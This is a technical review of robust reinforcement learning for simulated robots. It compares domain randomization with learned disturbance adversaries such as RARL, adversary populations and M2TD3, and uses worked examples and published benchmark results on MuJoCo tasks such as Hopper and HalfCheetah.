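# Learned Disturbance Adversaries Versus Domain Randomization: What the Comparisons Show

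## The two training methods and what each one optimizes

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, a reward function gives the result a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Roboticists use it to produce controllers, which are programs that read a robot's joint angles and speeds many times a second and set how hard each motor pushes. They do most of this training in a physics simulator, where falls do no damage.

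A controller trained in simulation can fail when it meets conditions the simulator did not contain, such as a heavier robot, a slicker floor or a person bumping into it. Two methods are commonly used to prevent this. Domain randomization (DR) redraws the simulator's physical parameters at random during training. Adversarial training adds a second neural network, a disturbance adversary, which learns to make the controller fail by pushing it or changing the physics, within a fixed bound. Both methods aim for a robust controller, one that keeps working when conditions change, but they define robustness differently in mathematical terms. Either method can therefore do better in a comparison, depending on which definition the test measures.

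### How a controller learns, and why it breaks

Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot used in much of this literature, is an example. Its controller is a neural network that takes in eleven numbers (positions and velocities of the body parts) and outputs the torques at the robot's three joints. MuJoCo, the physics engine used in most of these experiments, computes how the body moves in the next fraction of a second, and the reward function rewards forward motion. This loop repeats until the robot falls or time runs out, which ends the episode. The total reward over an episode is the return. The training algorithm collects a batch of episodes, shifts the network's weights in the direction that raises the return, and starts again, often for several million time steps.

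Ordinary training does all this in the nominal simulator, with default mass, default friction and no outside forces, so the return does not measure performance under any other physics. A gait that works only at the default friction scores just as well as one that works at any friction, so training does not favor the more robust gait.

Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, trace the gap between simulator and reality to omitted physical effects, wrongly estimated parameters, and errors from solving the equations of motion in discrete steps. Simulators often underestimate friction, for example, and a controller trained with too little of it may send motor commands too weak to move the real robot. A wrong parameter can also make the whole system unstable, endangering the robot and anyone nearby. The review reports a consensus that more accurate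 simulation alone will not close the gap.

### Domain randomization

The designer first chooses which parameters to vary, usually mass and friction, and sometimes motor delays, sensor noise or terrain. Muratore and colleagues advise starting with a small set, because the work needed to estimate a controller's performance grows exponentially with the number of randomized parameters. The designer then sets a range for each parameter. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) multiplied Hopper's friction and torso mass by factors between 0.7 and 1.3. For HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional, two-legged runner, they used 0.1 to 0.9 for friction and 0.5 to 1.5 for mass. All settings within the chosen ranges form the uncertainty set, the conditions the controller is meant to withstand.

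Training then differs from the ordinary kind in one step. At the start of each episode the program draws a value from every range, usually with equal probability across the range, and configures the simulator accordingly. The physics stays put until the episode ends. The controller does not observe the draw, so it has to find behaviour that copes with whatever comes up. Write θ for the controller's weights, ξ for the drawn parameters, p(ξ) for the distribution they come from and J(θ, ξ) for the expected return under those parameters. Domain randomization solves

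$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\big[\,J(\theta,\xi)\,\big]$$

Domain randomization looks for the controller with the highest average return over p. The designer chooses p, and the basic method keeps it fixed throughout training.

Muratore and colleagues call drawing the simulator's parameters once per episode the most common approach, but add that it lacks a rigorous theoretical justification. There are good practical reasons for it. Redrawing at every time step would greatly increase the variance of the training signal and can make the simulation physically inconsistent. In a stack of cubes whose side lengths keep changing, for example, neighbouring cubes overlap or lose contact. Some designers instead push the robot with random forces at every step. Because this method has no learned adversary, it is a valuable control for separating the benefit of practising under pushes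 from the added benefit of a second network learning to aim them.

### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues introduced the best-known adversarial method, RARL, in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017). It builds on an idea from control theory that a modelling error acts on the robot like an extra force. For example, higher friction than expected amounts to additional forces at the points of contact, directed against the motion. If modelling errors do act this way, a controller that withstands every force up to some limit should also withstand wrong masses and wrong friction, without anyone having to list in advance all the parameters that might be off.

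The adversary in RARL is a neural network of the same size as the controller's. At each time step it takes the same state as input and outputs forces, which the simulator applies to body parts that the designers selected. It pushes the foot in Hopper, both feet in the two-legged Walker2D, and the torso and both feet in HalfCheetah. Each push has a maximum magnitude. The training is zero-sum, meaning that whenever the controller receives a reward r, the adversary receives −r.

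Both networks start from random weights. The algorithm first freezes the adversary, runs episodes in which both networks act, and uses those episodes to improve the controller for a block of updates. It then freezes the controller, collects new episodes, and improves the adversary for another block. The algorithm repeats these two steps, for 500 rounds on the locomotion tasks in the original work. The adversary has to keep learning because a controller trained against an adversary that never changes may overfit to it.

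With φ for the adversary's weights and R(θ, φ) for the controller's expected return when both networks act, the goal is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \min_{\phi}\; R(\theta,\phi)$$

This max-min objective is to find the controller whose return is highest when the adversary does its worst. It includes no probability distribution over disturbances. Instead, the force cap limits which disturbances the controller faces in training. With a cap of zero, the method reduces to ordinary training. Pinto and colleagues describe the effect of raising the cap in terms of conditional value at risk, which is the average return over only the worst fraction of cases. A stronger adversary corresponds to a smaller and worse fraction. Too high a cap ruins the training, because an adversary with enough force can always stop the robot from doing its task, which leaves the controller with nothing to learn from.

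Alternating updates can miss the solution to a max-min problem. Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, demonstrate this with the function y² − x² + αxy, where the controller picks x to make it large and the adversary picks y to make it small. The solution is x = y = 0. If the two sides take turns giving their best replies, the controller picks x = (α/2)y and the adversary picks y = −(α/2)x. With α = 4 and a start at y = 1, the replies are x = 2, y = −4, x = −8, y = 16, and they keep growing in size without limit. RARL's updates come in limited blocks and do not reach the best reply each time, which reduces the problem, but Tanabe and colleagues argue that it does not go away. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, add that the adversary can learn faster than the controller and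 settle on disturbances so aggressive that training becomes unstable.

Even if training went smoothly, a controller could overfit to its single adversary, as Vinitsky and colleagues point out. Suppose a robot is learning to walk east while one adversary supplies the wind. If the adversary settles on wind from the north, the robot can walk well by leaning north by the right amount at every step, but the same lean may topple it when the wind stops or reverses. High return against its own adversary is therefore weak evidence that a controller is robust. These difficulties make every experiment in which RARL loses harder to interpret, because the max-min goal may have been the wrong one for the test, or the training may never have come near it.

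### One name, several adversaries

The name "RARL" is used for more than one algorithm. In the 2017 original, the adversary applies a new force to the robot at every time step. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) include force settings modelled on it in *RRLS*, a benchmark suite for robust reinforcement learning, with each component of the force between −3 and 3. But to reproduce RARL, they recommend a wrapper in the same software that lets an adversary change simulator parameters such as mass and friction during the episode, without applying any force.

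*Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) observes that the main robust methods let the adversary choose physical parameters at each step without regard to the previous choice. If a pendulum's mass and rod length are uncertain, for example, the adversary can make it heavy and long at one instant and light and short at the next, which can't happen to a real pendulum. Controllers trained against such an adversary become very conservative because they prepare for situations that may never occur. The paper therefore sets a limit, L, on how far the parameters may move between consecutive steps. The parameters stay fixed within an episode when L is zero, and the adversary can again choose any of them at each step when L is as wide as the whole uncertainty set.

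Tanabe and colleagues use the name RARL for yet another method, in which the adversary ignores the robot's state and outputs a single parameter value. This fits their assumption that the true parameters are unknown but stay fixed during an episode, as with factory-made robot arms that all differ slightly. The adaptation is reasonable, but the result is closer to domain randomization that searches for the worst setting than to a network that pushes on a robot's foot. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two approaches by timing. Adversaries generate disturbances step by step, whereas randomization sets the physics at the start of the episode. Between the two, the survey places "adversarial domain randomization", which learns the distribution of parameters so as to hinder the controller.

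Adversaries differ in what they can change. In the experiments of Vinitsky and colleagues, the adversary adds its output to the controller's own motor commands, with a quarter of the controller's range. A comparison with "an adversary" therefore means little unless the reader knows what that adversary could change. If a baseline adversary that picks a friction coefficient does badly, that is almost no evidence about one that applies forces.

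### What the choice of distribution does

The two objectives can rank the same two controllers differently. In this invented example, friction takes one of three values and the controllers earn the following returns.

| Controller | Low friction | Normal friction | High friction | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 10 |
| B | 55 | 60 | 60 | 58.3 | 55 |

Controller A is fast but falls on ice, while controller B is slow but stays upright on every surface. Randomization with equal probabilities ranks A first because its average score is higher, 70 against 58.3. The max-min objective ranks B first because its worst-case score is higher, 55 against 10. Either ranking can be appropriate, depending on where the robot will be used. A suits a warehouse with a dry floor, and B might be the better choice for a hospital in a cold country.

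Domain randomization can also favor B if only the distribution changes. If low friction comes up with probability p, and normal and high friction share the rest, the average return of A is 10p + 100(1 − p), or 100 − 90p, and that of B is 55p + 60(1 − p), or 60 − 5p. B overtakes A when p exceeds 40/85, about 0.47. So a designer who draws low friction in half of all episodes gets the controller that an adversary would have produced, without training one. This is the basic argument that well-tuned randomization can do as well as an adversary.

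Randomization can imitate the max-min choice only for some values of p, as a third invented controller shows. Controller C returns 58 at low friction and 20 at the other two settings. Its worst case is 20, so the max-min objective still chooses B. Under randomization, however, C averages 20 + 38p, which exceeds B's average once p is greater than 40/43, about 0.93. A designer who trains almost entirely on low friction because it is the hard case therefore gets C instead of B. Randomization reproduces the max-min choice only when p is between roughly 0.47 and 0.93. That range is easy to calculate from a small table of returns, but with several parameters and no table, the designer has to search for it, and every trial takes a full training run. That search is part of the tuning budget, the effort that goes into choosing a method's settings. An adversary is supposed to do the search automatically,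 but its own settings, especially the force cap, also need tuning.

Vinitsky and colleagues found a tradeoff similar to controller A's on HalfCheetah when the friction range was poorly chosen. Even a better distribution over friction values cannot reproduce everything that a force adversary does. On Hopper, the adversary of Pinto and colleagues learned to push horizontally against the motion while the robot was in the air, and to counteract gravity and reduce friction while the foot was on the ground. A friction value drawn once, before the episode begins, cannot depend on what the robot is doing at each moment, as these disturbances do.

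### Four ways to test a finished controller

Once training ends, experimenters freeze the controller's weights, remove its training partner if it had one, and test it. They do this for several seeds, meaning independent training runs of the same method, because two runs that differ only in their random numbers can give very different results. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 controllers for each task, while later studies typically use ten seeds per method. The tests fall into four groups.

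To measure average return over changed parameters, the experimenter runs the controller under various masses and friction values and takes the mean. Domain randomization maximizes this same average, so the test favours it, especially when the test ranges match the training ranges. Vinitsky and colleagues trained their randomized controllers on exactly the ranges of their validation test and described them as an especially strong baseline. They then added eight held-out tests in which some body parts had the highest friction coefficient and the others the lowest, a combination that never occurred in training.

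Tanabe and colleagues measure worst-case return over a grid, with ten evenly spaced values along the range of each uncertain parameter. One parameter gives 10 settings, two give 100 and three give 1,000. They run 30 episodes at every setting, average the returns, and report the lowest average as the worst-case return. The same runs also yield the average return across settings, and the method that does best on one measure can differ from the method that does best on the other. The worst-case return is an estimate, since performance may be worse at settings between grid points. The parameters also stay fixed within each episode, which matches the conditions in training against an adversary with one fixed parameter choice. An adversary that changes the physics at every step trains its controller for harsher conditions than this test includes.

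In a fixed-push test, the experimenter chooses the disturbances beforehand and applies the same ones to every controller. Lee and Lee test a series of force levels, including one above the training limit, and report total cost, where lower is better. Because the pushes do not adapt to the controller's weaknesses, the test is milder than the max-min objective. It is also the natural way to check whether random-force training would have done just as well.

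**Freshly trained attackers.** The experimenter freezes the controller and trains a new adversary against it from scratch, as Pinto and colleagues did in one of their experiments. This test comes closest of the four to the max-min objective, because the adversary can learn to exploit that particular controller's weak points. Vinitsky and colleagues use a variant that needs less computation, testing each controller against adversaries from other seeds that were not used in its training. In both cases, the measured return is only an upper bound on the true worst-case return, because a poorly trained adversary can make a fragile controller look robust.

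## Average return when mass and friction change

When Pinto and colleagues introduced RARL in 2017, they trained controllers at one mass and one friction value, then tested them at other values. Controllers trained against an adversary lost less of their return than ordinary ones. The case for a disturbance adversary starts from that result, but the result does not show how an adversary compares with domain randomization, because none of the experiments included a randomized controller.

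### The 2017 experiments

Pinto and colleagues used five tasks, including the walking and hopping robots already described (Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D). The others were InvertedPendulum, in which a cart must keep a pole upright, and Swimmer, a three-link robot that propels itself through a viscous fluid. The adversary pushed the centre of the pole in InvertedPendulum and the centre of the robot's body in Swimmer. For comparison, the team trained ordinary controllers in the nominal simulator with the same learning algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), for the same number of rounds.

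"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" (RARL) first compares the controllers in the nominal simulator, with no disturbance. The best RARL controller returned 5,444 on HalfCheetah, 7 percent more than the best ordinary controller (5,093), and 5,854 on Walker2D, 8 percent more (5,418). It was slightly behind on Hopper (3,590 against 3,614) and Swimmer (354 against 358), and both reached 1,000 on InvertedPendulum.

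When Pinto and colleagues sorted the 50 controllers for each task by return, the gap was wider among the lower-ranked controllers. RARL had the clearest advantage on HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Hopper, where fewer of its runs ended with a poor controller. This makes the tests with changed physics harder to interpret, because a controller from a failed run scores badly at every mass and friction value, including the defaults. A method with fewer failed runs can therefore look more robust to changed physics partly because it trains more reliably.

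Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (RARL) varies the mass of the pole in InvertedPendulum and of the torso in HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D. It varies friction only for the last three, which touch the ground, and varies mass and friction together for Hopper and HalfCheetah. It omits Swimmer because changes in mass and friction barely affect that robot. The results appear as curves and heat maps. When friction moves away from its training value, return drops sharply for the ordinary controllers and less for the RARL controllers. RARL also scores higher at most combinations of mass and friction.

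Muratore and colleagues point out that the adversary in RARL does not change the simulator's parameters. The RARL controllers therefore had not trained with a heavier torso or a slicker floor before the test, yet they transferred better to both. This fits the idea that modelling errors act like extra forces.

The baseline was weak, however, because the ordinary controllers had trained at a single friction value and the test varied friction. Pinto and colleagues considered training across many simulators but rejected it. They argued that nobody can list every parameter that might be wrong, and that a controller that maximizes its mean return over a set of simulators is likely to fail in a different one. These arguments are reasonable, but they are not experimental evidence. They cited EPOpt, a 2016 method that randomizes the simulator and trains on the worst cases, but did not run it. The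 2017 experiments therefore show only that training against a force adversary is better than no robustness training.

Mandlekar and colleagues did include a randomized baseline, according to the review by Muratore and colleagues. On four MuJoCo tasks, controllers trained with adversarially chosen randomization generalized slightly better to changed parameters than controllers trained with a fixed randomization scheme. The adversary calculated its disturbances analytically and was not a second network trained by reinforcement learning, so the result is only indirect evidence about RARL.

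### Randomization against one, three and five adversaries

Vinitsky and colleagues ran the missing comparison in 2020, on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, a four-legged robot that moves in three dimensions. Their adversary works through the motors. If s is the robot's state, a the controller's command, ā the adversary's command and f the physics, then each step of length Δt follows

$$s_{t+1} = s_t + f(s_t,\; a_t + \bar a_t)\,\Delta t$$

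The program limits the two commands separately. If it had limited only their sum, a controller could have cancelled the adversary by always running its motors at the limit.

Vinitsky and colleagues suspected that one adversary was too few, so they also trained controllers against groups of three and five. At the start of each episode, the program picks one adversary from the group with equal probability, and that adversary acts for the whole episode. Each adversary learns only from the episodes in which it acted. The adversaries differ because they start from different random weights and learn from different, noisy data, not because the training rewards them for being different. Every run used 700 batches of 100,000 time steps, or 70 million steps, regardless of how many adversaries shared them.

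Vinitsky and colleagues call the randomized controller an "oracle" because it trained on the validation ranges. The eight held-out tests mix the highest and lowest friction but do not change the mass. For Hopper and HalfCheetah, the floor is one of the parts whose friction changes. The table gives mean returns over ten seeds.

| Robot | Test | No hardening | DR | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries |
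|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Validation | 1,182 | 2,662 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 |
| Hopper | Held-out | 472 | 1,636 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| HalfCheetah | Validation | 5,659 | 3,864 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 |
| HalfCheetah | Held-out | 5,592 | 3,656 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant | Validation | 6,336 | 6,743 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 |
| Ant | Held-out | 2,908 | 3,613 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

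On Hopper, training with a single adversary gave a slightly lower average return than no hardening on the validation test and about twice the return on the held-out tests. Randomization was far better than either. Three adversaries did almost as well as randomization on the held-out tests, with 1,598 against 1,636. That difference is too small to be meaningful, because the returns on the individual tests have standard deviations of several hundred points.

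The two controllers have nearly the same average, but their returns on individual tests differ greatly. The randomized controller returned between 1,560 and 1,710 on all eight tests. The controller trained against three adversaries returned between 2,080 and 2,240 on five tests but only about 600 on the other three, barely more than an unhardened controller gets on those tests. All three failures were on the low-friction floor, though the same controller did well in a fourth test with that friction. Randomization therefore had a much better worst result, 1,560 against about 600. The two objectives would suggest the opposite, since randomization aims at the average and adversarial training is supposed to protect the worst case.

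On HalfCheetah, by contrast, the randomized controller came last on all eight held-out tests and on the validation test, whose ranges it had trained on. Vinitsky and colleagues attribute much of this to the friction range, and randomization came out ahead once they replaced that range with a better one. Among the adversarial methods, five adversaries did best, with the top score on seven of the eight tests. A single adversary scored on average 72 points higher than no hardening, about 1 percent. All of that gain comes from one test, in which the torso, head and front thigh had high friction and everything else, including the floor, had almost none. The single adversary raised the mean return on that test from 4,400 to 5,110, but on the other seven it averaged about 20 points lower than no hardening.

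On Ant, randomization had the highest average return on all eight held-out tests and raised the mean by 24 percent. The adversaries raised it by 10 to 12.5 percent, and the number of adversaries made almost no difference. The mean was 3,206 with one, 3,272 with three and 3,203 with five. On four of the tests, every method averaged below 1,400, and on three of those four, a single adversary did better than three or five.

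Vinitsky and colleagues conclude that a group of adversaries is about as good as randomization and avoids its typical failure. The scores are consistent with this, but randomization won on one robot, lost badly on another with an unsuitable friction range, and tied on a third, where the two controllers had opposite strengths. Randomization did better against a single adversary, which is what RARL uses, winning clearly on Hopper and Ant and losing only on HalfCheetah, where the adversary had added almost nothing.

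### Why one adversary may not be enough

To find out what had gone wrong with the single adversary, Vinitsky and colleagues tested controllers against adversaries from training runs with different seeds, using 20 trials for every pairing. The controllers trained against one adversary scored well against their own but very badly against any other run's. The other adversaries had the same limits on what they could do, so a controller that had solved the max-min problem should have withstood them too, and these controllers had instead learned to beat one particular opponent. The controllers trained against three adversaries held up against adversaries from every seed.

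Vinitsky and colleagues raise a less favorable explanation for the second result, which is that the adversaries in a group may be weaker. Three of them share the 70 million steps that a single adversary would get, so each trains for about a third as long. Vinitsky and colleagues answer that the groups also improved the scores under changed friction, which weak opponents would not explain. That answer is convincing for Hopper, where three adversaries raised the held-out mean from 913 to 1,598, but it is very weak for Ant. Also, each reported score for the groups of three is an average over all three adversaries from a seed, so it could conceal one adversary that reliably topples the robot if the other two are harmless. The swap test is good evidence that training against one adversary can fail, but it did not include a randomized controller, so it does not show how one would have done against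 the same adversaries.

Vinitsky and colleagues explain the failure with the example of a robot that has learned to lean into one adversary's north wind and topples when the wind turns south. Most reinforcement learning programs add randomness to the adversary's output, usually by having the network set the centre and width of a bell curve and drawing an action from it at each step. This does not solve the problem. The wind is still predictable if the curve is narrow, and if it is wide, the gusts come from both sides and cancel out over time, so the robot learns to expect no wind on average. Either way, the robot does not learn that a strong, steady wind may come from either side. If there are two adversaries, one for each direction, and the program picks one at the start of every episode, the robot has to learn a gait that survives both.

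A player with a pure strategy always follows one rule, while a player with a mixed strategy chooses among several at random. Vinitsky and colleagues note that the contest between controller and adversary may have no stable solution in pure strategies. Rock paper scissors has none because every fixed choice loses to some other choice. Most adversarial training still searches for one controller and one adversary.

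Randomly picking an adversary at the start of each episode is close to what domain randomization does with friction. Both methods sample once per episode and train the controller to maximize its average return over the samples. However, the designer chooses the range of friction values, while the adversaries learn their disturbances during training.

Oddly, the group should make no difference if training worked perfectly. With R(θ, φ) as before and n adversaries drawn at random, each adversary minimizes only its own term of the average, so

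$$\min_{\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(\theta,\phi_i) \;=\; \min_{\phi}\, R(\theta,\phi)$$

If every adversary found the most damaging disturbance, all n terms would be equal and the average would be the same as for one adversary. The benefit of using several must therefore come from the way imperfect training proceeds. Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, prove a similar identity for their own variant and draw the same conclusion. Vinitsky and colleagues say they have no compelling theory of why several adversaries help. The identity suggests that the single adversary's poor scores in 2020 are weak evidence against the max-min objective, because the swap test indicates that training never came near solving it.

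Dong and colleagues also criticize the equal weighting, arguing that training a controller for its average performance over all adversaries puts too little weight on the worst case. Their method trains it only against the k adversaries that currently hurt its performance most, so the 2020 method is the special case in which k is the size of the whole group. They report that their version produces more robust controllers on several MuJoCo tasks. Equal weighting is less clearly a defect when the test measures average return, because that test also weights all its settings equally.

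On Hopper, Vinitsky and colleagues tried groups of up to eleven adversaries, at which point their machines ran out of memory, with ten seeds for each size. The held-out return rose up to three adversaries, then roughly declined. They suspect that each adversary gets too little practice when many share the same number of steps, but they did not test this separately.

### What the 2020 design favoured

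A single adversary helped on nearly every task in the 2017 experiments but often did not in the 2020 ones. Vinitsky and colleagues conjecture that the 2017 adversary's hand design made the difference, because Pinto and colleagues had chosen the points on the legs where its forces would do the most harm. This is plausible but untested, since the 2020 experiments did not include a force adversary. The 2020 study also used a different learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), updated the controller and the adversaries together rather than alternating between them as RARL does, and tested different ranges of mass and friction. Any of these changes could explain part of the disagreement.

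The restriction to the motors matters more for the comparison with randomization. An adversary that can only add a little torque at the joints cannot reproduce a large change in the robot's mass, or a floor that gives way under the foot. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge this and add that it may have lowered their adversaries' scores. The randomized controller trained on the same quantities that the tests changed, and its training covered the whole range used in the validation test. The held-out tests were fairer. On Hopper, the randomized controller's return was 39 percent lower on the held-out tests than on the validation test, while the return of the controller trained with three adversaries was 22 percent lower. Even so, the held-out tests only used new combinations of friction values from the randomized controller's training, and they did not change the mass.

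The score was a mean, which also favoured randomization. Given these advantages, randomization's strong results on Hopper and Ant are expected, but its loss on HalfCheetah is surprising.

### Later benchmarks

Four years later, Zouitine and colleagues repeated the comparison under more uniform conditions in their benchmark suite, RRLS. Every method used TD3 as its learner, with the same network architecture, five million training steps and ten seeds. On each of five robots they varied three parameters at once, which for Hopper were friction, torso mass and thigh mass. They then tested every controller on an even grid over the same ranges and rescaled the average returns so that plain TD3, trained in the nominal simulator, scores 0 and the max-min method of Tanabe and colleagues scores 1. The last column below shows results for an adversary that blends its command with the controller's, much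 like the one Vinitsky and colleagues used.

| Robot | DR | RARL | Action adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.65 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| HalfCheetah | 2.31 | −1.30 | −0.58 |
| Hopper | 2.08 | −0.99 | −0.85 |
| HumanoidStandup | 1.15 | 0.47 | −0.83 |
| Walker | 1.22 | −0.35 | −1.08 |
| Average | 1.68 | −0.30 | −0.58 |

Randomization has the highest average return on every robot, although scores on HumanoidStandup, where a humanoid has to get up from the floor, vary too much between runs to support a conclusion. RARL and the action adversary do worse on average than training without hardening. Zouitine and colleagues expected randomization to lead on this measure. They treat RARL's poor result as an example of how robust training can produce controllers of little practical use.

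That verdict is too harsh on the 2017 method. Judging by the wrapper that Zouitine and colleagues recommend, their RARL adversary changes the physics instead of applying forces. The ranges are also very wide. Hopper's friction runs from 0.1 to 3.0, with a default of 1.0, while Vinitsky and colleagues stayed within 30 percent of the default. A controller trained for friction that may jump across such a range at every step is likely to be slow on an ordinary floor. On Walker, RARL also learned much later than the other methods and settled only near the end of training, so more steps might have helped it. These points do not account for the size of the gap. On Hopper, the default torso mass of 3.53 lies outside the tested range of 0.1 to 3.0, so the plain TD3 controllers were never tested at the mass they trained with, and RARL still scored below them.

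*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) is a larger benchmark that includes both methods. On Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D, the randomized controllers trained with gravity, body morphology and motor strength within 10 percent of their defaults and were tested up to 40 percent away. Most of the test settings were therefore new to them, which removes one of the advantages of randomization. A separate test on Hopper changed the dynamics in other ways, such as gradually weakening the motors or occasionally pushing the torso with 60 newtons. Domain randomization scored best in that test.

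Some of randomization's lead over RARL may come from the learning algorithm. The randomized controllers learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), and the RARL controllers learned with PPO or TRPO. Chen and colleagues find that methods of the SAC type, which reuse old experience, generally score higher on these walking robots anyway. Comparing each method with its own learner would help, but their table of such gains combines randomization and RARL into one family. That family gains 6.6 points on a normalized scale (95 percent interval 3.8 to 9.6), and each method's share is unknown. Their library includes a version of randomization built on PPO, which could be compared with RARL using the same learner, but they ran it only on a humanoid and a drawer-opening arm, where they did not test RARL.

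## Worst-case return over a grid of simulator parameters

A controller can have a high average return and still fall on one kind of floor. To find such failures, experimenters test the controller at many settings across the uncertainty set and report the lowest return. RARL mostly does worse than randomization on this test, even though max-min training optimizes for the lowest return and randomization does not. M2TD3, another adversarial method, beats randomization on about two thirds of the tasks on which they have been compared.

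### What the grid measures

If R̂ₖ is the mean return at setting k, and K is the number of settings, the test yields two scores:

$$R_{\text{worst}} = \min_{1\le k\le K} \hat R_k, \qquad R_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat R_k$$

Each training run gives one such pair, and the published score is the mean over runs. If one run's controller fails on ice and another's fails with a heavy torso, both failures lower the published score.

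Chance also lowers the measured minimum. Suppose a controller is equally good at every setting and its returns are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With 30 episodes per setting, as in the experiments of Tanabe and colleagues, the lowest of 10 measured means lies on average 0.28σ below the true value. The lowest of 100 lies 0.46σ below it, and the lowest of 1,000 lies 0.59σ below. Zouitine and colleagues ran only five episodes per setting, at which the shortfall over 1,000 settings would be about 1.45σ. A finer grid is less likely to miss a weak point, but it also raises the chance that the lowest mean reflects bad luck. This effect is largest for controllers whose returns vary most.

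### M2TD3, RARL and randomization on 19 tasks

Tanabe and colleagues built 19 tasks from six MuJoCo robots. The number in a task's name is the number of parameters that vary; Ant 2, for example, varies the masses of the torso and one leg. The team trained every method ten times per task, for two, four or five million steps depending on the number of varying parameters. Their proposed method is M2TD3 (Max-Min TD3).

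M2TD3 builds on TD3, which trains two kinds of network. The actor is the controller, and the critic estimates the return from taking a given action in a given state. M2TD3 also gives the critic the simulator's parameters, so it can estimate how the same action would turn out with a heavy torso or a slick floor. The adversary is a parameter value rather than a network. Each update shifts that value to lower the critic's estimate and shifts the controller to raise it. RARL makes these two changes in alternating blocks, and its critic does not take the parameters as input. M2TD3 keeps five candidate values and updates only the one with the lowest estimated return. It replaces any candidate that drifts close to another or rarely has the lowest estimate. Early in training it samples parameters uniformly from the whole set, as domain randomization does, and later it samples mostly near the candidates.

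Having several candidates helps for much the same reason that several adversaries helped on Hopper in 2020. On InvertedPendulum 1, where only the mass of the pole varies, worst-case return averaged 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten. HalfCheetah 1 suggests why. During training, the friction value that hurt the controller most kept moving among 0.1 and 4.0, the ends of the range, and 0.5, which is near the default. Training against only one of these values would have left the controller vulnerable to the others.

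Tanabe and colleagues compared M2TD3 with uniform randomization over the same set, and with their version of RARL, whose adversary picks one parameter value. The table counts the tasks on which one method scored higher than another. M2-DDPG is M2TD3 rebuilt on DDPG, the algorithm that TD3 improved on.

| Comparison (19 tasks) | Worst-case return | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| DR beat RARL | 18 | 19 |
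| M2TD3 beat DR | 13 | 6 |
| M2-DDPG beat DR | 7 | 0 |
| M2-DDPG beat RARL | 19 | 19 |

M2TD3 had the higher worst-case return on 13 of the 19 tasks, and randomization had the higher average return on 13, but many of these wins were narrow. On worst-case return, M2TD3 led by more than two standard errors on seven tasks (the three Ant tasks, both pendulum tasks, HalfCheetah 2 and Hopper 2). Randomization led by that much on one, a HalfCheetah task with a reduced friction range. Ten runs each are too few to tell which method is better on the remaining eleven.

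On InvertedPendulum 1, randomization averaged 932 out of a possible 1,000 but scored only 318 at its worst setting. A controller that balanced perfectly at nine of the ten masses and failed at one would get the same scores. Tanabe and colleagues report that the randomized controller did well over most of the range and badly with light poles. Failing at one setting in ten lowers the average only a little, so randomization does little to correct it. M2TD3 scored 822 at its worst setting and had a slightly higher average, 966.

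RARL beat randomization only on HumanoidStandup 3, by 55,400 to 54,100, a gap much smaller than the standard error of either score. Its returns on the other tasks were often extremely poor. On Walker 3, its worst-case return was about zero, compared with 1,320 for randomization and 1,940 for M2TD3. RARL scored below plain TD3 on 16 of the 19 tasks, although TD3 had trained only in the nominal simulator.

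Tanabe and colleagues also tested M3DDPG, which assumes the worst parameter value separately at each step. M2-DDPG had the better worst-case return on 17 of the 19 tasks. They attribute this to the mismatch described above between an adversary that changes the physics at every step and a test that holds it fixed. Because the two methods share a learner, the result is fairly clean evidence for that explanation.

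### The learner behind the 18 wins

Randomization ran on TD3 in this study and RARL ran on DDPG, so the 18 wins don't separate the effect of the training method from that of the learning algorithm. Replacing TD3 with DDPG in the study's own max-min method lowered its worst-case return on 18 of 19 tasks, sometimes drastically, as on Walker 2, where it fell from 3,140 to 850. The change also reduced the method's wins over randomization from 13 to seven. If the DDPG version, M2-DDPG, had been used to represent all max-min training, randomization would have appeared better in the worst case.

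The learner does not fully explain RARL's results, however, because M2-DDPG also used DDPG and beat RARL on all 19 tasks by both measures. Tanabe and colleagues attribute the gap to RARL's alternating updates, which often fail to converge. Their method also differs from RARL in other ways, including the extra input to the critic and the five candidates, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the updates. It does show that an adversary with the same goal and the same learner can do far better than RARL did.

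They also ran RARL on TRPO, the algorithm used in the 2017 original. Randomization still had the better worst case on 18 of 19 tasks. The exception was now Ant 3, where RARL scored −32 and randomization −320. Neither controller is useful there, since an ordinary controller earns about 3,000 on Ant in the nominal simulator. The TRPO version had a higher worst case than the DDPG version on 11 of the 19 tasks, but neither version did well against randomization. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that the TRPO version did poorly partly because TRPO needs more data, since it learns only from fresh episodes while DDPG and TD3 reuse old ones.

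In a separate experiment, they replaced the changing parameters with forces, trained RARL with TD3 as well, and estimated the worst case by training new adversaries against the finished controllers. Randomization still did better than RARL on four of five robots, all but Swimmer. This is not the grid test, but both methods used the same learner.

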